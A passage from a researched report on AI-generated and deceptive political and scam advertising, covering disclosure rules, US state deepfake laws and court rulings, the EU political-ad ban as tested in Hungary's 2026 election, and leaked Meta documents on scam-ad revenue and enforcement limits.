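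With a new column, researchers could count the advertisers who declared AI use, but not those who should have and didn't, because an undeclared AI ad looks the same in the archive as an ad that needs no label. To calculate a compliance rate, they need a list of AI ads from another source, such as Wesleyan's. They could check which of its 160 or so ads without a disclaimer ran on Meta or Google, and whether the archive shows the platform's own label for those ads. Some may have one, since Wesleyan looked for disclaimers in the ads themselves, and a campaign can tick Meta's box without putting a disclaimer in the video.

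Meta can enforce its identity check for political advertisers more easily than its AI disclosure rule, because the advertiser must send a document that Meta can inspect. For AI content, Meta relies mostly on what the advertiser discloses, although software can recognise the output of some AI tools and Instagram automatically labels images from certain editing programs. A campaign may not know whether its ad contains AI content, because it often hires consultants and designers who use AI without mentioning it.

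The penalty also gives advertisers little reason to declare. If Meta catches an undeclared ad, it rejects the ad, and the campaign can declare it and resubmit. In the earlier formula, the advertiser's loss from a first offence is therefore close to zero, so even a high chance of detection wouldn't deter much. The duty to declare also doesn't stop someone who intends to deceive, as the unlabelled stimulus ad showed, so the rule works best on campaigns that want to be seen to follow it.

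### What nearly 13,000 campaigns published

Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI-detection software on what campaigns published, rather than relying on campaigns to declare their AI use. They listed 12,977 candidates in general elections from 2023 to 2025 for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor. They found 8,171 campaign websites and 4,246 X accounts, and added 2,076 campaign emails from a public archive. They did not include paid ads or video, so the study measures how much campaigns use AI in general and whether they disclose it, but not how many political ads contain deepfakes.

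The researchers tested text with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and dropped passages too short to test. They tested images by asking an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, whether AI had made them. Then they gave each candidate a score from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content).

The software flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20% lower. Average scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, but not between 2023 and 2024.

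The rise may partly reflect who was running, since the 2025 candidates were a small and unusual group. In 2024, 44 states held regular legislative elections for 5,807 seats. In 2025, only two states did, for 180 seats, plus 95 special elections. The only US House elections that year were a handful of special elections.

Errors in the image detector are a bigger problem for the totals. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested it on 340 images labelled in an earlier study, half of them AI-generated. It agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time. Misses made up 16.5% of the images and false alarms 5.2%, so the detector missed about a third of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others.

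At that false-alarm rate, the detector would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if no campaign had used AI. It flagged 6.1%, so its false-alarm rate on campaign images must have been lower than in the check, but nobody knows how much lower. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the earlier study's labels. The 6.1% could be mostly images made with AI or mostly false alarms. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, as long as the detector makes similar mistakes on each group.

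Detection errors matter less for the finding that there was almost no disclosure. The researchers searched the campaign websites and found only one statement that a site contained AI content. They also read 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged, and none had a disclosure from the candidate or X. If half of those images were false alarms, about 250 AI images would still have gone unlabelled.

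Spending records were little help in identifying AI-generated campaign material. Gueorguieva and colleagues matched 129 candidates to reports of payments for AI tools, but their software detected no AI in about half of those candidates' material. Many of the tools were for phone calls, text messages or transcription, and only four candidates had reported paying for one that makes images, audio or graphics. The reports also don't show the use of free tools.

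### State laws and the courts

Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 states that passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025. Some prohibit deceptive synthetic content about candidates, and others allow it with a disclosure. Most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Oregon's test is whether the altered version would give a reasonable person a materially different impression. Wisconsin's law is broader because it isn't limited to deceptive content. Colorado requires deepfakes to carry embedded metadata that identifies the tool and the time of creation. Washington State requires campaigns to report whom they paid for ads with synthetic media, and how much.

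Courts have ruled against the most ambitious of these laws. In September 2024 California passed AB 2839, which banned distributing materially deceptive content about candidates, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that cloned Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and X later joined the challenge. A federal judge suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks. In August 2025 the judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, and AB 2839 because it violated the First Amendment.

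In January 2025, however, a federal judge declined to suspend Minnesota's criminal ban, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The judge found that Kohls, who had also sued there, made labelled parodies that the law probably didn't cover, and that the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long.

Other states that try to make platforms police political deepfakes could lose in court, as California did. A platform may remove a deceptive ad under its own rules, but a state law ordering it to do so has to survive challenges under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. A law requiring campaigns to label their own ads is easier to defend. Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed a national version in October 2026, with a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on altered video and audio of candidates.

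It is doubtful whether the state laws have changed what campaigns do. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates in states with a law in force to earlier candidates in the same state and to candidates elsewhere in the same year. Across all offices, they found no difference in the amount of AI content. Federal candidates covered by a law used slightly less, but state and municipal candidates did not. Because the study made several such comparisons, one modest difference could easily appear by chance, and Gueorguieva and colleagues say it is not evidence that the laws caused the difference.

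Another of their models, which also includes differences between states, gives the opposite result. In it, candidates covered by a prohibition scored about 15% higher for AI use, and those covered by a disclosure law about 6% higher. This doesn't show that the laws encourage AI use, because states where campaigns were already using more of it may have been quicker to legislate.

Neither result fairly tests whether the laws achieve their purpose. The laws target deceptive images, audio and video, but the researchers measured all AI content, including a website's policy page drafted with a chatbot. A law could stop every deepfake in a state without visibly changing that average.

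### What a label does to viewers

Labels are meant to stop viewers from believing that a fake scene happened, but the available evidence is more about how they affect the reputation of whoever publishes the ad. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. That gives campaigns a reason to avoid the label, even when the content is harmless.

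Voters' stated views are consistent with this. Greenwood reports an October 2026 survey of likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. It found that 95% considered it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, which deceives people much less. Voters may therefore punish a campaign that labels a harmless AI voice-over as well as those that fake videos of their opponents. Surveys are poor guides to how people vote, but campaigns pay attention to them.

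Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still be influenced by the misinformation in it. The Paxton ad shows how this could happen. A viewer who reads the notice learns that the desk and the crayons are fake, but not which of the words Talarico really said.

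## The withdrawal of political ads in the EU, tested in Hungary

In the United States, Google and Meta sell political ads and ask advertisers to declare AI content. In the European Union they stopped selling political ads in autumn 2025, just before a new regulation on such ads took full effect on 10 October. Their bans are a simpler test of ad review than the American disclosure rules, because a reviewer only has to decide whether an ad is political, not whether a video is true or made with AI. Outsiders can check the results by reading the ads in the archive.

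### What the regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) covers any ad by or for a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a minister, unless it is purely private or commercial. It also covers ads from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, at any level from the EU to a town council. The regulation does not restrict what an ad may claim, and the labels it requires don't cover the use of AI to make an ad.

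A company that publishes political ads must ask advertisers to declare whether an ad is political. It must label each political ad with the sponsor's name and any election it concerns, and publish a notice of how much the sponsor paid and where the money came from. The notice must also disclose whether the company stopped an earlier version for breaking the regulation. The company must keep these notices for seven years, even for ads it removes. In the last month before an election, it has 48 hours to process a complaint about an ad. In the last three months, it may not sell election ads to sponsors controlled from outside the EU.

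The rules on targeting are the strictest. A platform may use personal data to choose who sees a political ad only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising.

### Why Google and Meta stopped selling

Google announced its exit in November 2024. Google vice president Kroeber-Riel (2024) complained in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the EU's definition of political advertising was too broad for the company to identify such ads reliably at scale. Google also lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries and expected key technical guidance only months before the deadline. It had already stopped running political ads in France, Canada and Brazil over similar rules. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) focused more on the targeting limits,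 which Meta said would leave it with a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users". Google completed its withdrawal on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October.

Google complained about the difficulty of identifying political ads, but it also has to identify them to enforce its ban. The ban makes this harder in one respect. The regulation requires sponsors to declare their political ads truthfully, so honest advertisers identify themselves, whereas under a ban an advertiser who declares an ad as political can't run it. Google avoids the labels, records and consent forms, but it has to find every remaining political ad on its own.

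Meta's ban covers ads about "social issues" as well as elections, and it affected some advertisers who weren't campaigning for anyone. CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that news organisations across Europe found that Meta had removed their ads on political and social subjects.

### Hungary after the ban

Hungary was a hard test for the bans. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010 and faced a difficult election on 12 April 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, government-affiliated advertisers paid for 87% of the roughly €10.6 million that political advertisers spent on Google and Meta in Hungary. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó et al., 2025), a December study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, found that most of this advertising had disappeared. Many of the biggest spenders had no ads left, and others ran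 ads that were far less political.

Some plainly political ads still got through. The government advertised its "National Consultation", a mass questionnaire that Orbán had described as a way to mobilise supporters. One ad on Google read, "The West's puppets want to raise taxes." Google put one copy under Beauty and Personal Care and another under Arts and Entertainment. It put at least one ad recruiting people to Fidesz's online groups under Autos and Vehicles. Hunyadi and colleagues could not tell whether Google had deliberately narrowed its political category or its software was making mistakes in a small language.

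Meta has no such subject categories, so an ad that its filter misses runs as an ordinary ad. The researchers followed the National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group that advertised AI-generated videos. One deepfake showed Péter Magyar, leader of the opposition TISZA party, raving in a straitjacket. In a cartoon, a fox warned animals on the banks of the river Tisza about a coming property tax. Hungarians would have recognised the reference to the party at once, but software or a foreign reviewer could easily have missed it.

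From 10 October the group launched 76 ads for eight AI-generated videos, and by 4 December Meta had removed 47 of them (62%). Ten of the 47 had run for less than an hour before removal, and 18 for at least a week. The group placed one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classed 21 as political and nine as not. Because the video was the same each time, the difficulty of recognising a political cartoon can't explain the different decisions.

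The removals came late. The most popular video had 28 million views in a country of fewer than ten million people, so many people must have seen it repeatedly. The one video the group did not advertise had 28,000 views.

Krekó and Molnár later extended the count to 15 February 2026. By then Meta had labelled 89 of the group's 94 ads (95%) as political, but the group had already spent at least HUF 56 million (€148,360) on them. Meta sometimes reclassifies an ad as political after it has finished running. This lets researchers see what the ad cost, because Meta publishes spending figures only for ads it considers political, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who saw the ad. Meta can therefore label most political ads and still give voters almost no protection.

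The ban removed a lot of political advertising. Before it, government-affiliated actors had spent about €9.2 million in nine months, or roughly €1 million a month. The National Resistance Movement's known spending after the ban comes to about €35,000 a month. That figure is a minimum for one advertiser, and Fidesz's new online groups also ran more than 4,000 ads on Meta to attract or engage members, so total spending on ads that got around the ban was higher. Still, the ban seems to have been far better at reducing the volume of political advertising than at stopping advertisers determined to get around it.

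### Four pages in one constituency

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Enforcement Gap*, a September 2026 report by Political Capital and Alliance4Europe, a civil society group that monitors disinformation. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues traced four Facebook pages that aimed AI-generated videos at one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 registered voters. Together the pages ran 662 ads, and Meta eventually classed most of them as political.

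| Page (in English) | Created | Ads | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Our War | 20 December 2025 | 379 | Realistic war scenes |
| Not Our Way | 27 February 2026 | 112 | Realistic war scenes, some identical to those above |
| Dog Adventures | 19 February 2026 | 121 | Cartoons for a small opposition party, against TISZA |
| For a Clean Future! | 17 February 2026 | 50 | Realistic videos of two real candidates, for a small opposition party, against TISZA |

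The two small parties, the Two-Tailed Dog Party and the Democratic Coalition, disowned the pages that claimed to support them. Voltsichina and colleagues think the most likely purpose was to split the opposition vote and help the governing party's candidate, who lost to TISZA's candidate.

### The page with 121 ads

Dog Adventures had no ordinary posts. It opened on 19 February and had at least one ad running on each of the next 50 days, until 10 April, two days before the vote. In that time it promoted five videos.

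The operators ran eight ads for the first video over three weeks, then picked up the pace with 30 for the second. The last three videos overlapped in the final fortnight. The fourth, which suggested that TISZA's candidate was comfortable with Fidesz's "robbery", is the clearest example of the method. Its 37 ads launched on eight days between 30 March and 9 April, with ten each on 1, 5 and 8 April and one or two on each of the other days. Each ad ran for one to three days. On 8 April, 17 were running at once, so removing any one of them had little effect.

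Across the five videos, the researchers found that in 111 of 116 cases (96%) a new ad for the same video started on the day an earlier one ended or the day after. The 116 cases exclude one ad for each video from the total of 121. The 111 cases can't all be one-for-one replacements, because when the operators launched ten copies of the fourth video on 1 April, only three earlier copies had ever existed. The figure is better evidence that the videos were continuously available than that the operators responded to 111 separate removals.

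Meta classed all 121 ads as political. The most widely seen reached 158,687 accounts, more than twice the number of registered voters in the constituency. Many of those accounts can't have belonged to voters there, and Meta only estimates where users live, so the campaign's local reach is uncertain, though clearly not negligible.

### Single ads and whole campaigns

Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that Meta enforces its ban ad by ad, while the campaigns run across many ads and several pages. The best evidence comes from the page Not Our War, because the archive recorded Meta's reasons for many of the removals. The page launched 70 ads in January, of which Meta removed one. In February it launched 233 and Meta removed 175, and in March it launched 76 and Meta removed 65. By then Meta was removing most of the page's ads, but the page could keep buying new ones.

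Meta treated identical videos inconsistently. On 6 February the page launched ten ads for a video in which a young father is conscripted and killed. Meta removed five within four days for violent content and left the other five running until 23 February. The operators then changed the opening scene. When Meta began removing the video for being political instead, which no edit could fix, they went back to the original version and kept relaunching it.

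Not Our War launched ten ads for another video on 24 February, and Meta had removed them all as political by 28 February. That day, the same video appeared in an ad on Not Our Way, a page created the day before. The ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts. Meta then stopped it along with five newer copies, and the video disappeared after one more short attempt to advertise it.

Faster removal would not be enough to stop a campaign like this, because even if Meta took down every copy within a day, the operators could keep the video running by posting a new one each day. Meta could instead compare each new ad with videos it has already removed, and block the page or the payer after a few matches. It already had software to find copies of banned ads for nudify tools, and the Hungarian ads should be easier to detect, since many were exact copies and Meta had already judged their content.

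Meta may have penalised the operators without the archive showing it. Three of the four pages were no longer available by August 2026, though either Meta or the operators could have taken them down. Any action Meta took during the campaign did not stop Dog Adventures from advertising every day.

### What the platforms did with reports

Researchers reported suspicious material directly to the platforms during the campaign. Political Capital sent Meta 1,739 items, including posts and ads, and Meta removed 73% of all the items and 61% of the ads. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking organisation, reported 86 links, and Meta removed 77% of them. Meta usually answered within a day, except at weekends, but on election day it answered within one or two hours.

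Meta's decisions on AI content didn't follow its own policy, which is to put informative labels on unlabelled AI videos of politicians. When Lakmusz reported three pages with such videos, Meta removed two of the pages and took no action on the third.

Google removed none of the 15 ads that Political Capital reported and sent no written reply. The ads promoted a government "National Petition" and were nearly identical to ads that Meta had taken down. All 15 came from one campaign, so Google may have made a single bad decision. It may also have treated the petition as official information, which the regulation exempts if it isn't designed to influence an election.

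The TikTok case concerned accounts rather than ads. Political Capital reported a network of 105 accounts that appeared to be acting in coordination, and TikTok replied that it had found no current violations. TikTok closed the reports quickly and did not explain how it had checked, so the researchers could not judge whether it was right.

The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' ads still running in Ireland in September. It reported that Meta says it rejects non-compliant ads "when made aware of them". That is consistent with the Hungarian figures and leaves much of the detection to journalists and volunteers.

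### How far the Hungarian evidence goes

The archive gives the first and last day of each ad but often not why it stopped. Some of the Dog Adventures ads may have reached the end of their booking, in which case relaunching them was normal advertising practice. The pattern still looks like evasion, but the exact number of removals is unknown. The archive also doesn't record when Meta classified an ad as political, or whether viewers saw an AI label.

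Nobody has identified who ran the four pages, and Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim that the pages had a common origin. The researchers chose these pages because they looked suspicious, so the results can't show what share of political ads Meta catches.

Hungary may be close to the worst case for enforcing the withdrawal, because its governing party is rich and platforms have little reason to invest in Hungarian. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political ads, found in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that only a few hundred political ads ran despite the withdrawal before a state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Germany. They reached few people, and very few came from official campaigns.

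Hungary also lacked national enforcement. Liberties, a European civil rights group, reports that the country's justice ministry confirmed in January 2026 that it had not assigned an authority to enforce the regulation or adopted the required penalties.

### The records that went with the ads

Under the ban, an anonymous page that passes off a political ad as an ordinary one avoids Meta's identity check, and Meta publishes the ad's spending only if it later reclassifies the ad. Google also hid its older political ads, and Hunyadi and colleagues found that only those it had moved to other categories were still visible. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), an essay by a researcher who had tracked political ads for five years, calls this the deletion of seven years of history.

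The essay also gives reason to doubt that the ban solved the problem of narrow targeting. Across more than 113 elections, a median of only 7% of an election's ad budget went to ads with three or more targeting criteria. Most advertisers used one criterion, usually location.

The disclosures that replaced the archives have been incomplete. After the October 2025 Dutch election, the same researcher examined 65 campaigns on a Dutch transparency site and found that only 43 reported which media they had used. D66, the election's biggest spender, did not report this for its €2.4 million campaign.

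The loss of records is a strong argument against the bans, but the old archives had the gaps already described, and the regulation would have required better ones if the platforms had kept selling political ads. The regulation provides for a single European database of online political ads. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), a voluntary pilot opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the regulation took full effect. Publishers do not have to use the database until its official launch, for which the European Commission had not set a date. Even then, Google and Meta would have few declared political ads to put in it unless they start selling them again.

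## What company records show about revenue and enforcement

Ad archives hold what Meta and Google choose to publish, but internal documents can show what staff estimated and what managers decided. A large set of Meta's internal documents has been reaching the public since November 2025. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reviewed documents written over four years by Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. Their reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes republished the articles. Reuters chose which passages to report, and Meta says they "present a selective view". Meta disputes what the figures mean, but not that its staff wrote them.

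### What bad ads earned

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of that year's revenue. The total covered ads for fake shops, fraudulent investment schemes, illegal online casinos and banned medical products. Staff also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

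The 15 billion a day is the number of times ads were shown, not the number of separate ads. At $7 billion a year, a thousand showings brought in about $1.28. The fake stimulus ad cost at most $3,000 and reached more than a million people, which is less than $3 per thousand people. Some of them presumably saw it more than once, so the cost per thousand showings would be lower still. The leaked figures are therefore at least of the right order of magnitude.

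A November 2024 document put Meta's earnings from the scam ads with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. That is $7 billion a year, the same as the other annual figure, so both probably cover much the same ads. According to Reuters, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, and the November document concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

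Even if Meta paid $1 billion in fines every year, that would be about 14 cents for each dollar it earned from these ads. Under the blocking formula, a platform that loses less on a fraud than it earns should never block anything, so fines of that size could not have justified any enforcement. Meta did block many ads, so it must have had other reasons, such as keeping the trust of users and honest advertisers. The same document recorded a decision by Meta's leadership to act only when regulation was imminent. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

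### What the figures imply about deepfakes

None of these estimates separates out synthetic media. Illegal casinos can advertise without deepfakes, and scammers can impersonate celebrities with ordinary photographs. The closest category is the one with the highest legal risk, which included ads that falsely claimed to represent a public figure or consumer brand. The $7 billion a year is therefore a rough ceiling on what Meta earned from fake endorsements it recognised as high risk, but nobody outside the company can say what fraction came from deepfakes.

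The documents show that in 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or big brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Meta may therefore have been less tolerant of faked celebrities than of other frauds, but its rules still had gaps. In April 2025 staff found an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister and had run $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said that Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

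Meta uses facial recognition to compare faces in ads with those of public figures. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that in tests this more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads that Meta detected and removed. Meta's older methods must therefore have missed more than half of the ads that the new system could find.

### Bans, strikes and higher prices

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters found that Meta banned an advertiser only when that estimate was 95% or higher.

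Under the blocking formula, a platform that cares only about money would choose a 95% threshold if it expected a fraud to cost it 1.05 times the ad's revenue plus about 5% of an honest advertiser's future business. For the earlier example of a $100 ad and $900 of future business, that is about $153. The threshold doesn't prove that Meta reasoned this way. Meta may have wanted to protect honest businesses, since a wrongful ban can ruin a small shop. The software's scores may also be inaccurate, so the share of frauds among advertisers scored at 95% could be higher or lower than 95%.

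Advertisers just below the threshold could stay, but in 2024 Meta began raising the price at which these suspected scammers could win an auction, which it called a "penalty bid". This should reduce scam ads, because some suspects lose the auction or find the ad unprofitable. It also raises what Meta earns from the suspects who remain. If the $100 ad in the example brings in $120, the threshold for profitable blocking rises from 95% to 97%. Stone said that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests that Meta lost more revenue than it gained from the higher prices.

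Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had already caught. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. That would help explain how six of the 63 scam advertisers in the Tech Transparency Project's study each spent over $1 million before Meta disabled their accounts. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

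For the first half of 2025, Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads counted towards the limit. Even if the team had made no mistakes, it could have blocked ads worth only about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned in six months from the legally riskiest scam ads.

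Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another Meta plan gives this some support. The company aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction of about $4.6 billion a year at 2024 revenue. One team with a $135 million cap could not have come close to that, so Meta must have expected most of the reduction to come from elsewhere. But the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and staff presumably treated the figure as a limit.

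### The China team

In 2024 Meta sold more than $18 billion of ads to Chinese companies that wanted foreign customers. Staff estimated that about 19% of that revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

Then Meta asked the team to pause. According to a late 2024 document, this was because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot" and "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share of banned ads was back up to about 16%.

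The fall from 19% to 9% was worth about $1.8 billion a year, or just over 1% of Meta's revenue. It also bears on Meta's usual explanation, that scammers keep changing their tactics, because they presumably did so in late 2024 too and the team still halved the share in six months. The rebound is harder to interpret because Meta paused the team and admitted new agencies at about the same time. But the new agencies brought in only $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke the rules. That half, about $120 million, is less than 1% of Meta's sales in China, so the pause probably mattered more, unless those agencies grew very quickly in 2025.

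Stone told Reuters that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it to disband. Fortune (2025) quotes Stone as saying that, under the change of strategy, teams were told to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, "not just from specific markets". In February 2025, however, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone said this was part of focusing on the worst risks to users worldwide.

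The large Chinese agencies also had special protection. If Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Protected accounts were responsible for more than 75% of that spending. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Stone said those numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

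This protection may also have helped the nudify ads that the Tech Transparency Project traced to GatherOne, one of the large agencies. Meta's own software can also supply the synthetic media. When Horwitz placed test ads promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's ad tool suggested ten new versions, some with AI-generated people, and offered to run them all.

### Testing Meta's reply

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no alternative figure. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, gave one at an advertising conference in February 2026. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026) reports that she said "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024. That is between $5 billion and $7 billion.

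Amin's estimate is closer to the leaked documents than it appears. The 10.1% covered banned goods and gambling as well as scams, while Amin's 3–4% covers only scams. Meta's correction also roughly confirms the smaller of its internal figures, the $7 billion that staff had attributed to higher-risk scam ads, which was 4.3% of its 2024 revenue.

Meta also points to user reports of scam ads, which Stone said had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reports depend on people noticing a scam and deciding to report it. In 2023 staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which would discourage people from reporting again. Convincing deepfakes also prompt fewer reports than clumsy ones. But Meta was ignoring reports before the 18 months began, so discouragement alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Scams probably did become less common, but the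 reports don't show by how much. Meta's own goal for 2025 was to cut revenue from prohibited ads by only 28%.

The reply also included the number of ads Meta had taken down. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports more than 134 million scam ads removed by early December 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at 159 million.

### Why removal counts say little

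Meta stopped 159 million scam ads in 2025, which would be nearly all of them if scammers tried to run 170 million, but about one in six if they tried to run a billion. The count would rise if Meta's review improved or if scammers submitted more ads.

Meta adds that it removed 92% of the 159 million ads before anyone reported them. That figure leaves out the scam ads Meta never caught, and it may depend on what Meta counts as a report. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes how Meta took down 26,255 pages in 2025 after reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian centre that studies disinformation and has priority status for reporting illegal content under EU law. Debunk.org estimates that those pages had run 5.9 million ads. If the other 8% of Meta's removals followed a report, that is about 12.7 million ads, and Debunk.org alone would account for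 nearly half of them. That is possible, but Meta may also count the ads on a reported page as its own discoveries, and some of the ads in Debunk.org's total were for illegal gambling.

Google's numbers are larger and just as hard to interpret. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, 602 million of which it linked to scams, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 5.1 billion, which makes the increase 63%. PPC Land reports that the number of advertiser accounts Google suspended fell 36% over the same period, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. Whether enforcement grew therefore depends on which count is used. Google says better AI let it block more ads while wrongly suspending 80% fewer advertisers, which may be true but can't be confirmed from these counts.

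*Meta has a scam problem*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, says that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, about three times the 134 million that Meta had reported for most of 2025. Platformer reads this as a sign that Meta does worse than its peers, but it could equally mean that Google attracts more scams or counts them differently. Google also suspended 700,000 advertisers in 2024 for impersonating public figures, which is the figure here most closely related to deepfake scams. Google's 2025 report sorts blocked ads into 16 categories, none for synthetic media.

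Google (2026) reports that it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Those totals include malware and financial fraud, so they don't show how many nudify tools the reviewers caught.

TikTok publishes removals as a share of uploads, but only for ordinary videos. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of everything uploaded. The share that broke its rules could be well above that. Global Dating Insights, a trade site for dating companies, reports that TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, a total that combines ads with videos, live streams, product listings and comments.

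Prevalence would be a useful measure. A platform estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of what users saw. Meta does this for other content, and put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The estimate depends on the method, since Meta says the figure was 0.06–0.07% before it changed how it trained reviewers. The highlights of Meta's 2026 report give prevalence for nudity and violence but only a removal count for scam ads, though Meta promises fuller data on scams later. Its staff had already estimated 15 billion scam ad showings a day in 2024. Outsiders could track progress if Meta published an updated figure along with the total number of ads shown.

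Meta gives one figure specific to sexual deepfakes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it removed more than 344,000 ads for nudify tools and sent legal demands to 46 companies. That is about thirty times as many ads as Indicator found between February and September 2026. The periods differ, and Meta's count may include ads it stopped before anyone saw them. Still, advertisers tried to run far more of these ads than outside counts suggest.

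### Cleaning up the search results

Outsiders can check a company's claims against its ad archive, but Meta has influenced what they find there. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library for scams, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Reuters reports that Meta's staff identified the terms and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, the staff had gone four days without finding such an ad. Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and Brazil.

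Stone said there was nothing misleading about this because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Facebook and Instagram. That is true of the ads staff found, and users who would have seen them benefited. But these searches miss scams that never use a common search term, so the library comes to look cleaner than the platform is. The problem is especially likely with deepfake scams, because the obvious way to look for them is to search for famous names. A drop in fake celebrity ads in the archive may therefore reflect Meta's searches as much as a change in scammers' behavior. Counts that start from payers or spending, as the Tech Transparency Project's did, should be less affected.

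### Advertiser verification

The main change in 2026 is in who can advertise without proving their identity. Google began phasing in verification for all advertisers in 2020 and now says more than 90% have passed. Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who weren't verified could lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta decided to verify everyone only where the law required it.

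Taiwan did require verification, with a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits there, and Meta complied. If that fine replaces the $150 loss in the earlier example, and the regulator catches every case, the threshold for blocking falls from 95% to about 0.6%.

Reuters reports that, in Meta's tests, verification quickly reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the few markets that require it, which include Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's government claims a 94% fall in scam ads that impersonate someone, but it had also set up its own AI scanning and a portal for public complaints. Neither figure covers the rest of the world. When Meta could no longer show an ad in Taiwan, its auction showed it more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, so some of the harm moved abroad and Meta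 recovered much of the revenue.

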